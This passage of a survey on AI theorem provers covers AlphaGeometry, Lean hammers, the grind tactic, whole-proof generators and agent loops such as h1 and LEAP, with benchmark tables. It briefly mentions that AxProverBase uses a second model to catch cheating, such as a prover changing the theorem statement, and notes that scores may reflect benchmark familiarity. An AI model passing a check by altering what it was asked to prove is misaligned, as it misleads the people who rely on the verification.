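Suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine first derives everything it can from the given facts but does not reach the goal. The model then proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC. When the engine runs again, it can use the facts that BD = DC and D lies on BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so their matching angles, including those at B and C, are equal. On harder problems, the model and engine keep taking turns until the engine reaches the goal or the system runs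 out of rounds.

The engine has two parts, which take turns until neither finds anything new. One is a deductive database, which applies rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one" to the points in the diagram. The other turns equalities between angles, ratios and distances into linear equations, using the direction of each line for angles and the logarithms of lengths for ratios. It then uses Gaussian elimination to find equalities that no single geometric rule would give. For example, if a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, then b and d both equal (a + c)/2, so b = d. A full run usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes on ordinary processors.

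The symbolic engine eventually runs out of deductions because its rules do not create new points. An unlimited number of points could be added, so the language model picks the few worth trying.

Few geometry proofs exist in a formal language, so Trinh and colleagues used the engine to produce the training data too. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and had the engine derive their consequences. For each consequence, a program traced the proof back to the facts it needed. When a proof used a point that the theorem's statement did not need, that point became an example of a useful construction. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included such a point. The model they trained on these has 151 million parameters, a twentieth the size of AlphaProof's network.

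### What the model adds to the engine

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 Olympiad geometry problems set since 2000 and compared it with versions that lacked some of its parts.

| System | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deductive database only | 7 |
| Full engine (database and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Full engine, with hand-written heuristics proposing points | 18 |
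| AlphaGeometry without pretraining | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine alone solved nearly half of the problems, and the model's constructions added 11 more. GPT-4 solved none when it had to write entire proofs in prose, and added only one to the engine's total when it proposed points. The hand-written heuristics added four to the engine's total when run on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computation.

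Pretraining used all the synthetic proofs, including those with no added points, while fine-tuning used only those with added points. Without pretraining, AlphaGeometry solved four fewer problems, which suggests that a model proposes better points if it also learns what the engine can deduce without help. AlphaGeometry was less sensitive to search size. It normally kept 512 candidate sequences of constructions at a time, but it still solved 21 problems when it kept only eight.

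AlphaGeometry 2 improved every part of the system. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested it on all the geometry problems from the Olympiads of 2000 to 2024, which they wrote as 50 formal problems. It solved 42, compared with 27 for the original system and 16 for the new engine alone. They estimated that an average gold medallist would solve 40.9.

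Much of the work went into the symbolic side. The problem language grew to cover 88% of those Olympiad problems, up from 66%. On 25 problems that the engine could not solve alone, the old engine took about 1,180 seconds to finish its deductions and the new one about 3.4 seconds. The new engine also allows two names for the same point. To prove that the intersection X of two lines lies on a circle, for example, the model can introduce X′, a point where the first line meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on the second line, then X and X′ are the same point, so X is on the circle.

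The model is now based on Gemini and receives more information from the engine before it proposes points. Its input lists the facts the engine has derived, the further facts that would follow if the goal were true, and other facts that hold numerically in the diagram. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove about the original problem.

Even so, a single guess from the model is rarely enough. Without a tree search, the system solved two of 26 problems that needed extra points when it used only the model's most likely output, and nine when it sampled 32 outputs. Chervonyi and colleagues also had their models write entire geometry proofs. Most of the individual steps were valid, but the models produced no complete proofs. They think language models may eventually manage without symbolic tools, but they expect the tools to remain essential until models are faster and stop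 making things up.

### Similar scores with little or no learning

AlphaGeometry's results show that the symbolic engine needs help, but they don't rule out getting that help from a better symbolic method instead of a neural network.

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, re-examined Wu's method, an algebraic procedure from the 1970s. It writes a geometry problem as polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points and checks whether the conclusion follows from the hypotheses. Trinh and colleagues had credited it with 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15, although they could not translate four of the 30 into their software's format. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine together solved 21 on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. AlphaGeometry gets the same score when its language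 model is not pretrained. Two of the 15 were problems AlphaGeometry had missed, so adding Wu's method to the full AlphaGeometry system raised its total to 27.

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more direct challenge by keeping the engine and replacing the model. Its system, HAGeo, runs entirely on ordinary processors. Adding points at random and rerunning HAGeo's engine solved 25 of the 30 problems. With heuristics for choosing points, HAGeo solved 28.

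These heuristics work better than AlphaGeometry's hand-written ones partly because they are based on the particular diagram. The older rules add a point wherever a fixed pattern appears. HAGeo computes coordinates for the whole diagram and searches for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. For six rounds it adds constructions, some picked at random from these candidates and some purely random, and then it runs the engine. On the 30 problems, it could repeat this up to 4,096 times.

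Duan and colleagues also collected 409 problems that are harder on average. HAGeo solved 64.3% of them with 2,048 attempts per problem, random points solved 49.9%, and AlphaGeometry solved 43.3%. To fit their time limit on a 64-core machine, they had AlphaGeometry keep only 16 candidate sequences instead of the usual 512. Their own engine was about 20 times faster. The test is therefore a better measure of what each system can do on modest hardware than of whether random points are as good as a trained model's.

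One reply is that learning matters most on the hardest problems, but at least one of the two most difficult of the 30 problems can be solved without it. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) presents TongGeometry, which solved all 30, and credits the learned value model that guides its search with a decisive part in those two, Problem 6 from 2000 and Problem 6 from 2008. HAGeo also solved the 2008 problem, with no neural network, by adding the feet of two perpendiculars.

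AlphaGeometry 2 is a stronger reply, since it solved all 30 problems and 42 of the larger set of 50. Duan and colleagues did not run it on their 409 problems, and they report no score for HAGeo on the 50. The evidence strongly supports using a fast engine, as all these systems do. It is still unclear how much a learned model adds to a fast engine with good heuristics, and 30 mostly easier Olympiad problems are too few to settle that.

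Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof for Problem 1 of 2020, so they score AlphaGeometry at 24 instead of 25. One step assumes that three points lie on a line, which the proof never establishes. AlphaGeometry uses its engine both to deduce and to check, and it has no separate kernel to catch such an error.

### Hammers

A hammer is a tool that tries to finish a goal inside a proof assistant by sending it to an outside automatic prover. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. The hammer selects facts from the library that may help, translates them and the goal into the outside prover's language, and, if that prover succeeds, rebuilds the proof in the proof assistant. The kernel then checks the rebuilt proof like any other, so the outside prover doesn't have to be trusted.

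The first hammer, Isabelle's Sledgehammer, dates from the 2000s, and Zhu and colleagues still consider it the most successful. It gave early language-model provers a ready-made engine for routine deductions. *Thor* (2022) trained a model to decide when to call a hammer. To prepare the training data, a program tried the hammer on steps of existing proofs and, where it worked, replaced the step with a marker that calls the hammer. The model could then learn to leave these steps to the hammer and write the others itself. It also had to do much less searching for the right library facts, a task language models did badly.

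*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) gave the model a larger share of the planning. The model turns a proof in prose into a formal sketch and leaves only the gaps to an automatic prover. One of the paper's examples is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. A proof can rest on the identity

28a² − 10a + 1 = 28(a − 5/28)² + 3/28,

where the right-hand side is clearly positive. Completing the square is the idea, and checking the identity is routine algebra that a prover can do. The prose draft does not even have to be correct, as long as it leads to a useful sketch.

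Lean had no general hammer until Zhu and colleagues built LeanHammer. It first tries Aesop, a Lean tactic that searches for proofs with a set of rules. It can also translate goals for Zipperposition, an outside prover. If Zipperposition finds a proof, LeanHammer passes the facts used in it to Duper, a weaker prover inside Lean, which must find its own proof from that much shorter list. The only learned part is the selector, a network of at most 82 million parameters that compares the current goal with every available library fact and returns those that seem most relevant.

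Zhu and colleagues tested LeanHammer on 500 Mathlib theorems kept out of the training data. Its standard configuration proved 30.1% of them, in an average of 6.6 seconds. Trying four configurations raised this to 33.3%, and combining selectors of three sizes raised it to 37.3%. With no selected facts, LeanHammer proved 16.9%, so the small network roughly doubled what the symbolic tools could prove.

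Even when Zhu and colleagues supplied the facts that appear in the human proofs, the four configurations proved only 43.0% of the theorems. More than half therefore failed for reasons other than the search for relevant facts, which Ju and Dong call the main bottleneck in many cases. Some theorems used features of Lean's logic that the translation could not handle, and others needed induction or arithmetic that the provers did not support. On projects outside Mathlib, the standard configuration proved 20.7% of theorems on average. These tests used whole theorems, whereas a hammer is usually used to close a single goal within a longer proof.

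### Grind and newer Lean tools

Lean's developers have added a strong solver tactic called `grind`. *The grind tactic*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, compares it to a shared whiteboard. The tactic assumes that the goal is false and writes down the known facts. Several small engines then add what they can deduce from the board, until two facts contradict each other. One engine handles equality, for example by deducing f(x) = f(y) from x = y. Another looks for library theorems that match expressions on the board. When deduction stalls, `grind` can split the problem into cases.

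`grind` has no single success rate, because the published tests use different collections of theorems. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) compares it with tactics that call outside solvers, including `lean-smt` and `querysmt`. On theorems about integers and natural numbers, `grind` did better than `lean-smt` but worse than `querysmt`. On theorems about lists, `grind` proved 439 and `lean-smt` proved 445. An earlier run had overstated `grind`'s performance, because Lean's library marks some theorems for `grind` to use, and it had "proved" several of these by citing the theorem itself.

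*Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (2026) tests a newer hammer, built on the outside prover Vampire, against `grind` and four other Lean tools. The six tools together proved 124,854 theorems. Only the new hammer proved 21,158 of these, which increased the total by 20.4% over what the other five proved between them. Every tool received the facts used in the original proof, so the test measures deduction alone. In practice, a person or a model would have to find those facts first.

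Symbolic engines are still improving without a language model, and adding learning inside them has so far brought much smaller gains. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to make some of the `grind` tactic's internal choices. Four models did no better than chance at predicting which case split would work. Learned rules that were always active tended to lose about as many proofs as they gained. Wang and colleagues got better results by running the ordinary `grind` first and using a learned intervention only after it failed. One such intervention, which looks ahead before choosing a split, proved five theorems on which `grind` had run out of time.

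## The case for writing the whole formal proof at once

In whole-proof generation, a language model writes a complete formal proof, and Lean accepts or rejects it. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry surround a model with a large amount of other software, most of which this approach omits.

A model that writes the whole proof can choose the main steps first and write each line with the later ones in mind. In their paper on ByteDance's Seed-Prover, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that interacting with Lean after every line is often "too granular to allow high-level reasoning".

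The design is also simple to run. Attempts are independent, so many machines can write proofs in parallel, and each finished proof needs only one check. By contrast, an AlphaProof search of 4,000 simulations can run about 24,000 tactics in Lean, six at each new state, although running one tactic takes less time than checking a whole file. The generator is an ordinary language model with extra training, so its developers can switch to a better base model when one appears.

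### Reasoning before writing Lean

Baldur, which pioneered whole-proof generation in 2023, combined a model that writes proofs with another that repairs failed ones, according to *OProver*. Later systems, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, combined whole-proof generation with tree search. By early 2025, the two approaches had similar results on miniF2F. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tree-search system in its comparison had solved 70.8% of the test problems, and STP, a whole-proof generator, had solved 67.6%.

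Whole-proof generation moved ahead in that comparison when models began to reason at length in ordinary language before giving a final proof. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) describes one of the first such models, Kimina-Prover, which the research group Numina and the company Moonshot AI trained from the general model Qwen2.5-72B. In a talk of the same title, Numina cofounder Jia Li (2025) said that explicit search is complex and takes a lot of computation, while earlier whole-proof models were fast but struggled with deep reasoning. Kimina-Prover "flattens" the search into one text, in which the model can try an idea, find a problem with it and try another.

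Kimina-Prover's output alternates between informal reasoning and snippets of Lean, and ends with the complete formal proof. Its developers taught it this format with about 20,000 examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. During reinforcement learning, they discarded outputs that had no Lean in the reasoning or whose reasoning did not cover the final code, because otherwise the format tended to collapse. The model gets no messages from Lean while it writes (*Kimina-Prover*, HKUST talk abstract), so it has to detect dead ends without Lean's help.

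DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a good test of how much the prose helps, because the same model can write proofs with or without it, depending on the prompt. On miniF2F, the 671-billion-parameter version used about nine times as many tokens per proof with prose, but it solved 82.4% of the problems with 32 attempts at each, compared with 78.3% with 8,192 attempts without prose. That is about 216,000 tokens per problem with prose and 6.2 million without, so for this model, reasoning at length about each proof was far more efficient than writing more proofs.

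Larger models also began to solve more problems than smaller ones, mainly when they had many attempts. On a single attempt, the 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover solved 52.5% of miniF2F and the 72-billion version solved 52.9%. With 1,024 attempts, they solved 70.8% and 77.9%. DeepSeek's 671-billion model led its 7-billion model by 3 percentage points on one attempt and by 7 on 8,192. The larger models seem to have at least a small chance on more of the problems, and repeated sampling makes them more likely to find those proofs.

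### Training on parts of hard theorems

Few existing texts show a mathematician's reasoning followed by a complete Lean proof, so Ren and colleagues had to create some. Their general model, DeepSeek-V3, could plan a proof but was poor at writing a whole proof in Lean. Their smaller 7-billion-parameter prover could handle short formal proofs but failed on many hard theorems, so they had DeepSeek-V3 write a proof sketch and the prover fill the gaps.

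Here is a small sketch of the same kind. It proves that two real numbers whose sum is 2 have a product of at most 1:

```
theorem prod_le_one (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  have h1 : b = 2 - a := by sorry
  have h2 : a * b = 1 - (a - 1)^2 := by sorry
  linarith [sq_nonneg (a - 1)]
```

Each `have` states an intermediate result, and the last line derives the theorem from h2 and the fact that squares are non-negative. The smaller model receives each gap as a separate theorem. It can use h1 as a hypothesis when proving h2, so only algebra remains. `linarith` proves h1, and `rw [h1]; ring` proves h2 by substituting for b and simplifying. A program then inserts the proofs into the sketch.

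Ren and colleagues looked for theorems that the smaller model could not prove as a whole, although it could prove every subgoal. They combined each completed proof with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, which gave them hundreds of examples for the first stage of training in prose reasoning. They also added the subgoals to the training problems in two versions, one with the earlier subgoals as hypotheses and a harder one without them.

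Over the course of training, the planner and the smaller prover together solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems. The finished 671-billion-parameter model reached 91.0%, so a single model could now do roughly what had previously taken two models and a program for splitting theorems. At first, its proofs often left out lemmas that its reasoning had proposed. Ren and colleagues added a penalty for this early in reinforcement learning, and accuracy improved, especially on theorems that needed many steps.

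### One training cycle

Most of the reinforcement learning depends only on whether Lean accepts the finished proof. One cycle for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 works like this:

1. The training program selects 256 theorems that are difficult for the model but within its reach.
2. The model writes 32 proofs of each theorem, or 8,192 in total. Each can be up to 32,768 tokens long, including the reasoning.
3. Lean checks every proof. A correct proof earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0.
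4. The program compares the 32 rewards for each theorem and adjusts the model to make the successful proofs more likely.

Lean therefore runs 8,192 checks in a cycle, one per proof, and none while the model is writing.

The comparison in the last step replaces the value network that AlphaProof uses. In its simplest form, it subtracts the theorem's average reward from each proof's reward. If 8 of the 32 proofs pass, the average is 0.25, so a correct proof scores +0.75 and a failed one −0.25. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem.

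The choice of training problems therefore matters a great deal. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) train only on problems that the model solves on some attempts but no more than 75% of them. Chen and colleagues exclude problems with a success rate above 25%. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep a problem if one to five of eight attempts succeed.

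### What a pass-or-fail reward leaves out

A proof with one mistake on its ninetieth line gets a reward of zero, the same as a proof that makes no sense. The reward does not identify the mistake, and training makes the correct steps in a failed proof less likely along with the wrong ones. A failure also does not show whether the theorem was provable. Lin and colleagues report that when people examined a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier Lean training set, they found that over 80% were misformalised.

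Developers have mostly kept the simple reward and changed the problems. Splitting theorems into subgoals helps because a model can earn a reward for proving part of an argument that it could not complete. Lin and colleagues also create new problems from failed proofs, using the Lean tactic `extract_goal` to turn each goal left open into a separate theorem. Some of these theorems are false, so the training set also includes their negations.

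Leang and colleagues used the error messages to sort failures into seven groups, such as invented theorem names, mismatched types and tactics that could not finish a calculation. A language model then wrote easier versions of each failed problem, aimed at the step that caused the failure. The reward is still pass or fail, but the training problems now depend on where earlier proofs went wrong. Other work changes the reward. *OProver* gives one for each round of repair, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) is about verifying the proving process as well as its result.

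Training on pass or fail has another cost. As Lin and colleagues trained their models further, the success rate on one attempt rose but the success rate over 32 attempts fell, because the proofs became too similar. This is a serious problem for a design that relies on many different attempts. Their remedy was to average the trained model with the model it had started from. If θ₀ stands for the original parameters and θ for the trained ones, the final model uses

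(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where α is between 0 and 1. The average restored some of the variety, and they applied it again after reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear how much of the recent progress comes from the reward. Leang and colleagues trained a model on verified proofs, ordered from easy to hard, and found that reinforcement learning then added only modest gains. They take this as a sign of good training data, but it could equally mean that a model gains little from a pass-or-fail reward once it has been trained on enough correct proofs.

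### Repairing a proof or starting again

The other main objection is that one early error can spoil the rest of the proof. Goedel-Prover-V2 addresses this by repairing failed proofs. The model receives the failed proof with Lean's error messages and writes a corrected version, for up to two rounds of repair. Half of the inputs in its reinforcement learning ask for a new proof and half for a first repair. With 32 attempts at each problem, repair raised the larger model's score on miniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4% and the number of PutnamBench problems it solved from 43 to 57.

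Repair works well for a wrong lemma name or a calculation that Lean cannot complete, but less well when the whole plan is wrong. Leang and colleagues found that later rounds of repair often kept the original mistake, and they prefer to discard a failed proof and start again.

They also point out that repair takes more computation than the number of attempts suggests, because the model has to read the failed proof and the messages as it writes. To estimate the work, they count how many earlier tokens the model attends to while it writes a new tokens after an input of m tokens:

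ma + a(a + 1)/2.

The first part covers the input, and the second covers the growing output. By this measure, a Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt with both repairs on PutnamBench takes about six times as much work as a fresh attempt, so a fair comparison sets 32 repaired attempts against roughly 190 fresh ones.

Leang and colleagues calculate that 1,024 fresh attempts by Pythagoras-Prover take slightly less work than 184 repaired attempts by Goedel-Prover-V2. The fresh attempts solved 88 problems and the repaired ones 86. But the two models were trained differently, so this near tie is weak evidence of which method is better.

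*OProver* provides a cleaner test because it varies the number of repairs for a single model while keeping the total number of proofs fixed. With a medium or large budget, the longest series of repairs it tested, 16 rounds, worked best on four of five benchmarks. On PutnamBench, the hardest, the model solved 11.3% of problems with a budget of 256 proofs split into 32 attempts of eight rounds, but only 10.7% with 16 attempts of 16 rounds. A model trained to repair its proofs evidently should do so, but on hard problems it also needs enough fresh starts. The test does not adjust for the extra text the model must process when repairing proofs, although *OProver* limits this by showing the model only its latest proof.

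A more radical response is to stop writing from left to right. Leang and colleagues also trained a diffusion model, which starts with gaps in place of the tactics and fills them in over several passes, so in principle it can settle a later step before an earlier one. It wrote proofs 2.58 times as fast as an ordinary model of the same size, but with 32 attempts it solved only 63.3% of miniF2F, compared with the ordinary model's 86.1%. This was partly because its training became unstable on long texts, so it could not learn from long chains of reasoning.

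### Seed-Prover and reusable lemmas

To limit the damage from an error, Seed-Prover has the model write separate lemmas and then a short proof that derives the theorem from them, rather than one long proof with intermediate results inside it. In the example above, h1 and h2 would become two lemmas with their own statements and proofs. Lean can check each one separately, so if the main proof fails, the system keeps every lemma that passed.

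The system stores these lemmas in a pool, along with their proofs, their difficulty and the lemmas they depend on. Later attempts can use anything in the pool, even from an attempt with a completely different plan. Seed-Prover has three settings, which use the pool to different degrees.

In the light setting, the model makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's messages and its own summaries. Chen and colleagues equate this to writing 64 to 256 whole proofs. This setting was enough to solve Problem 2 of the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, which took up to 8,192 attempts without revision. In the medium setting, the model also works separately on each difficult lemma that it needed but could not prove in the main attempt. The resulting proofs can exceed 1,000 lines.

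In the heavy setting, the model starts without a plan for the main proof and proposes about 5,000 statements that might be true and useful. If the problem asks for a function, for example, one statement might be that the function is injective or monotonic. The system then uses the light setting to try to prove or disprove each statement, which could take between 320,000 and 1.28 million whole-proof attempts for a single problem. After several days, it has thousands of proven facts. It ranks them by difficulty, relevance and proof length, and gives the model a few hundred to use in the main proof. Lemmas for which few proof attempts succeeded often turned out to be crucial.

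By this point, Seed-Prover is doing a kind of search. It keeps partial results, estimates which ones matter and chooses where to use more computation, much as AlphaProof does. But AlphaProof searches over proof states and adds one tactic at a time, while Seed-Prover works in larger units, searching over lemmas and writing a complete proof of each.

Search-based provers are moving toward the same middle ground. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a small tree-search prover modelled on AlphaProof. During reinforcement learning, its average proof shrank from 21.7 search steps to 5.2, while the median length of a step grew from 19 characters to 66. Many of the later steps combined several tactics, and Lean took over three times as long to run them.

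At the 2025 Olympiad, Seed-Prover proved Problems 3, 4 and 5 by the deadline and Problem 1 afterwards. As with AlphaProof the year before, experts translated the problems into Lean, and a general model suggested answers where a problem asked for one. Seed-Geometry, a separate ByteDance system that pairs a model with a symbolic engine, solved Problem 2, on geometry, in two seconds. Seed-Prover also proved 121 of 155 earlier Olympiad problems.

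### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The table gives scores on the miniF2F test problems and the number of PutnamBench problems solved, with the number of attempts in brackets. PutnamBench has grown over time, so the totals differ.

| System | Parameters | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, best | PutnamBench, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 72 billion | 68.9% | 80.7% (8,192) | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | 75.6% | 82.0% (8,192) | 23 of 658 (1,024, without prose) |
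| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192) | 49 of 658 (1,024) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 84.6% | 90.2% (8,192) | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1% | 92.2% (8,192) | 43 of 644 (32) |
| The same, with repair | 32 billion | 90.4% | 92.6% (1,024) | 86 of 644 (184) |
| Seed-Prover | undisclosed | – | 99.6% (medium setting) | 331 of 657 (medium setting) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | 86.1% | 89.8% (2,048) | – |
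| Pythagoras-Prover | 32 billion | 89.8% | 93.0% (2,048) | 93 of 672 (2,048) |
| OProver, with repair | 32 billion | 93.3% | 93.3% (32) | about 76 of 672 (32) |

Later comparisons list 47 PutnamBench problems solved by the larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2, instead of 49. Scores can also vary between laboratories. When OProver's developers ran the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 without repair, it solved 85.8% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, instead of 88.1%.

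Among open models in 2026, Pythagoras-Prover has the best results from fresh attempts alone. OProver scores higher on miniF2F, but each of its 32 attempts can include many rounds of repair. Without repair, it solves 88.4%, slightly less than Pythagoras-Prover. Seed-Prover, which ByteDance has not released, did far better than either on PutnamBench a year earlier, solving 201 problems in its light setting alone. We cannot tell how much of that lead comes from its lemmas and how much from a stronger model or more computation.

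Small models have improved enough that the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover beats DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model when each gets 32 attempts per theorem. Leang and colleagues trained it on texts of at most 8,192 tokens. When a proof and its reasoning together exceeded that limit, they kept only the proof. They also made about five variants of each training theorem and had the model write proofs for them, but never checked most of these proofs in Lean. In a sample of 2,000, 87.8% were correct.

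However, each new model can be smaller partly because a larger one has already found proofs for it to learn from, so its size understates the computation needed to produce it. Many of the proofs used to train Pythagoras-Prover came from Goedel-Prover-V2, whose first training proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

Some of the scores may also depend on familiarity with the benchmark. Leang and colleagues rewrote the miniF2F test problems into 488 variants, and every model they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals. The 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 fell 4.5 points to 83.6%, and Pythagoras-Prover of the same size fell 4.8 points to 85.0%, even though its training included variants of the same kinds.

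## The case for a general model working with the checker

Goedel-Prover-V2, OProver and Seed-Prover all build on earlier attempts instead of relying on a single pass. A model in an agent loop works this way throughout. It edits a formal proof over many turns and can call Lean, a Mathlib search engine or another program when needed.

People who formalise mathematics work in a similar way. They plan on paper, state the lemmas they expect to need, compile a draft, read the errors, look up a theorem's name, and return to the plan if a lemma turns out to be false. Supporters of this design argue that a strong general model can do the same without special training in Lean. General models can draw on mathematics written in prose, which is much more plentiful than formal mathematics, and they are already good at using tools and correcting code.

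A general model is also easy to replace with a better one. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) kept the same loop but replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond, the score rose from 81 to 90, and the cost per problem fell from $113 to $38. A general model doesn't depend on one proof assistant either. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam in Rocq.

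### What a simple loop needs

Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a simple agent, AxProverBase, to find out which parts of the loop matter. A general model writes a proof and Lean compiles it. If compilation fails, the model uses the error messages to try again. If it succeeds, a second model checks for cheating, such as changing the theorem statement.

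One experiment added the parts of a proving system one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 PutnamBench problems. The largest gain came from showing the model its last attempt and Lean's response. The next largest came from a longer memory. When the model kept its own notes, it proved 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost than when it saw its last five attempts, and its results varied half as much between runs. Searching Mathlib and the web helped least.

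The model works more closely with Lean in the h1 loop than in AxProverBase. AxProverBase allows one round of searches and then has the model rewrite the whole proof, whereas h1 lets it edit a file in small steps. Lean compiles every edit, and the model can search the library or test a fragment at any time. When the model submits the file, a separate program compares it with the original statement. After a rejection, a language model summarizes the work so far in notes, and the loop continues from the current file.

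These details make a large difference. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of the same 100 problems and AxProverBase solved 18. Search also helped h1 more, probably because the model could act on the results over many turns. Without its tools for searching and testing fragments, h1 solved 49.

A model with good tools can still stop too early. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 FATE-X problems in the coding agent Claude Code, and 73 when Moalla and colleagues added their instructions and Lean tools. It solved 83 in h1, which keeps the model working until a proof passes or the budget runs out.

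### How LEAP splits a problem

LEAP, a system from Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, gives the model a fixed way of planning. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro for every role in their main tests. The system handles each goal as follows:

1. Gemini writes a proof in prose and translates it into Lean. If Lean rejects the result, Gemini revises it with the help of the error messages and theorems from Mathlib.
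2. If this fails, Gemini writes a blueprint, which is a plan in prose for deriving the goal from simpler lemmas.
3. Gemini turns the blueprint into a proof sketch. The proof of the goal itself must be complete, and only the new lemmas may contain `sorry`.
4. Lean checks the sketch. Gemini, acting as a reviewer, also judges whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal and likely to lead to a proof.
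5. The system adds the lemmas as new goals, provided that no goal would end up depending on itself, and repeats the process for each one.

One of the paper's examples starts with an infinite sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂, … in which c₀ is not zero. The task is to show that, for some k, the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + c_k x^k has fewer than k distinct real roots. LEAP's sketch defines

K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂

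and chooses k to be the larger of 2 and K + 1. Suppose that this polynomial does not have fewer than k roots. The first lemma states that it must then have exactly k roots and degree k, and the second states that this implies k ≤ K. The other two lemmas state that k ≥ 2 and k > K, so there is a contradiction, which `linarith` finds.

The second lemma contains most of the mathematics, so LEAP makes another blueprint for it. If r₁, …, r_k are the roots, the standard formulas relating roots to coefficients give

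K = c₀²/r₁² + … + c₀²/r_k².

The product of these k terms is (c₀^(k−1) · c_k)², the square of a non-zero integer, so it is at least 1. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, their average is also at least 1, so their sum K is at least k. The blueprint splits this argument into seven lemmas and avoids division by working with products of roots.

LEAP stores goals and sketches in an AND–OR graph. Two plans in the graph can share a lemma, unlike two branches of AlphaProof's AND–OR tree, so LEAP has to prove the lemma only once. The blueprint may also include lemmas that the current sketch does not use, in case later goals need them. LEAP works through the graph depth first, following one plan down to its smallest lemmas and backing up when it gets stuck.

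### LEAP's results

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench, a new collection of 60 Olympiad-style problems that experts wrote in Lean. For comparison, they also tested the agent Numina-Lean-Agent, two models that wrote whole proofs, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that combines planning with tree search.

| System | Attempts per problem | Basic set (30) | Advanced set (30) |
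|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, whole proofs | 128 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole proofs | 128 | 6 | 1 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 13 | 7 |
| Aristotle | 2 | 23 | 6 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 23 | 13 |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 25 | 17 |

The LEAP paper describes the improvement over Gemini alone as a rise from under 10% to 70%. LEAP solved 70% of the problems, but Gemini alone solved 7, which is about 12%. Only about 2.4% of Gemini's individual attempts succeeded. A single LEAP attempt can involve hundreds of calls to the model, and the paper does not match the amount of computation the two systems use on this benchmark.

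A smaller test gives better evidence that feedback helps. On the basic set, Gemini solved 11 problems when it wrote one proof of each and revised it up to 20 times, and 6 when it wrote 128 separate proofs of each. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) also found that, with up to 32 tries, every model it tested did better by revising than by starting again. Goedel-Prover-V2, which normally makes at most two repairs, did not benefit in LEAP's test. It solved two problems with revisions and three without.

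Gemini seems to struggle mainly with writing long Lean proofs. When Kung and colleagues gave it correct prose proofs to translate into Lean, it still solved only 7 of the 60 problems, with 128 attempts at each.

Sharing lemmas between branches also helped. A version of LEAP that used a tree without this sharing solved 34 problems instead of 42. The full system solved every problem in algebra and number theory, but only 2 of the 8 advanced combinatorics problems and 2 of the 14 in geometry.

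On the 2025 Putnam competition, LEAP solved all 12 problems within two attempts each, while Gemini on its own solved none in 128. LEAP's reported running times add up to 822 minutes, and the model used about 28 million tokens, about 10 million of them on problem A5. LEAP has also handled much longer arguments. For part of a graph problem posed by Donald Knuth, it turned a proof of roughly 20 pages into over 5,000 lines of Lean.

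### Whether the model needs a fixed plan

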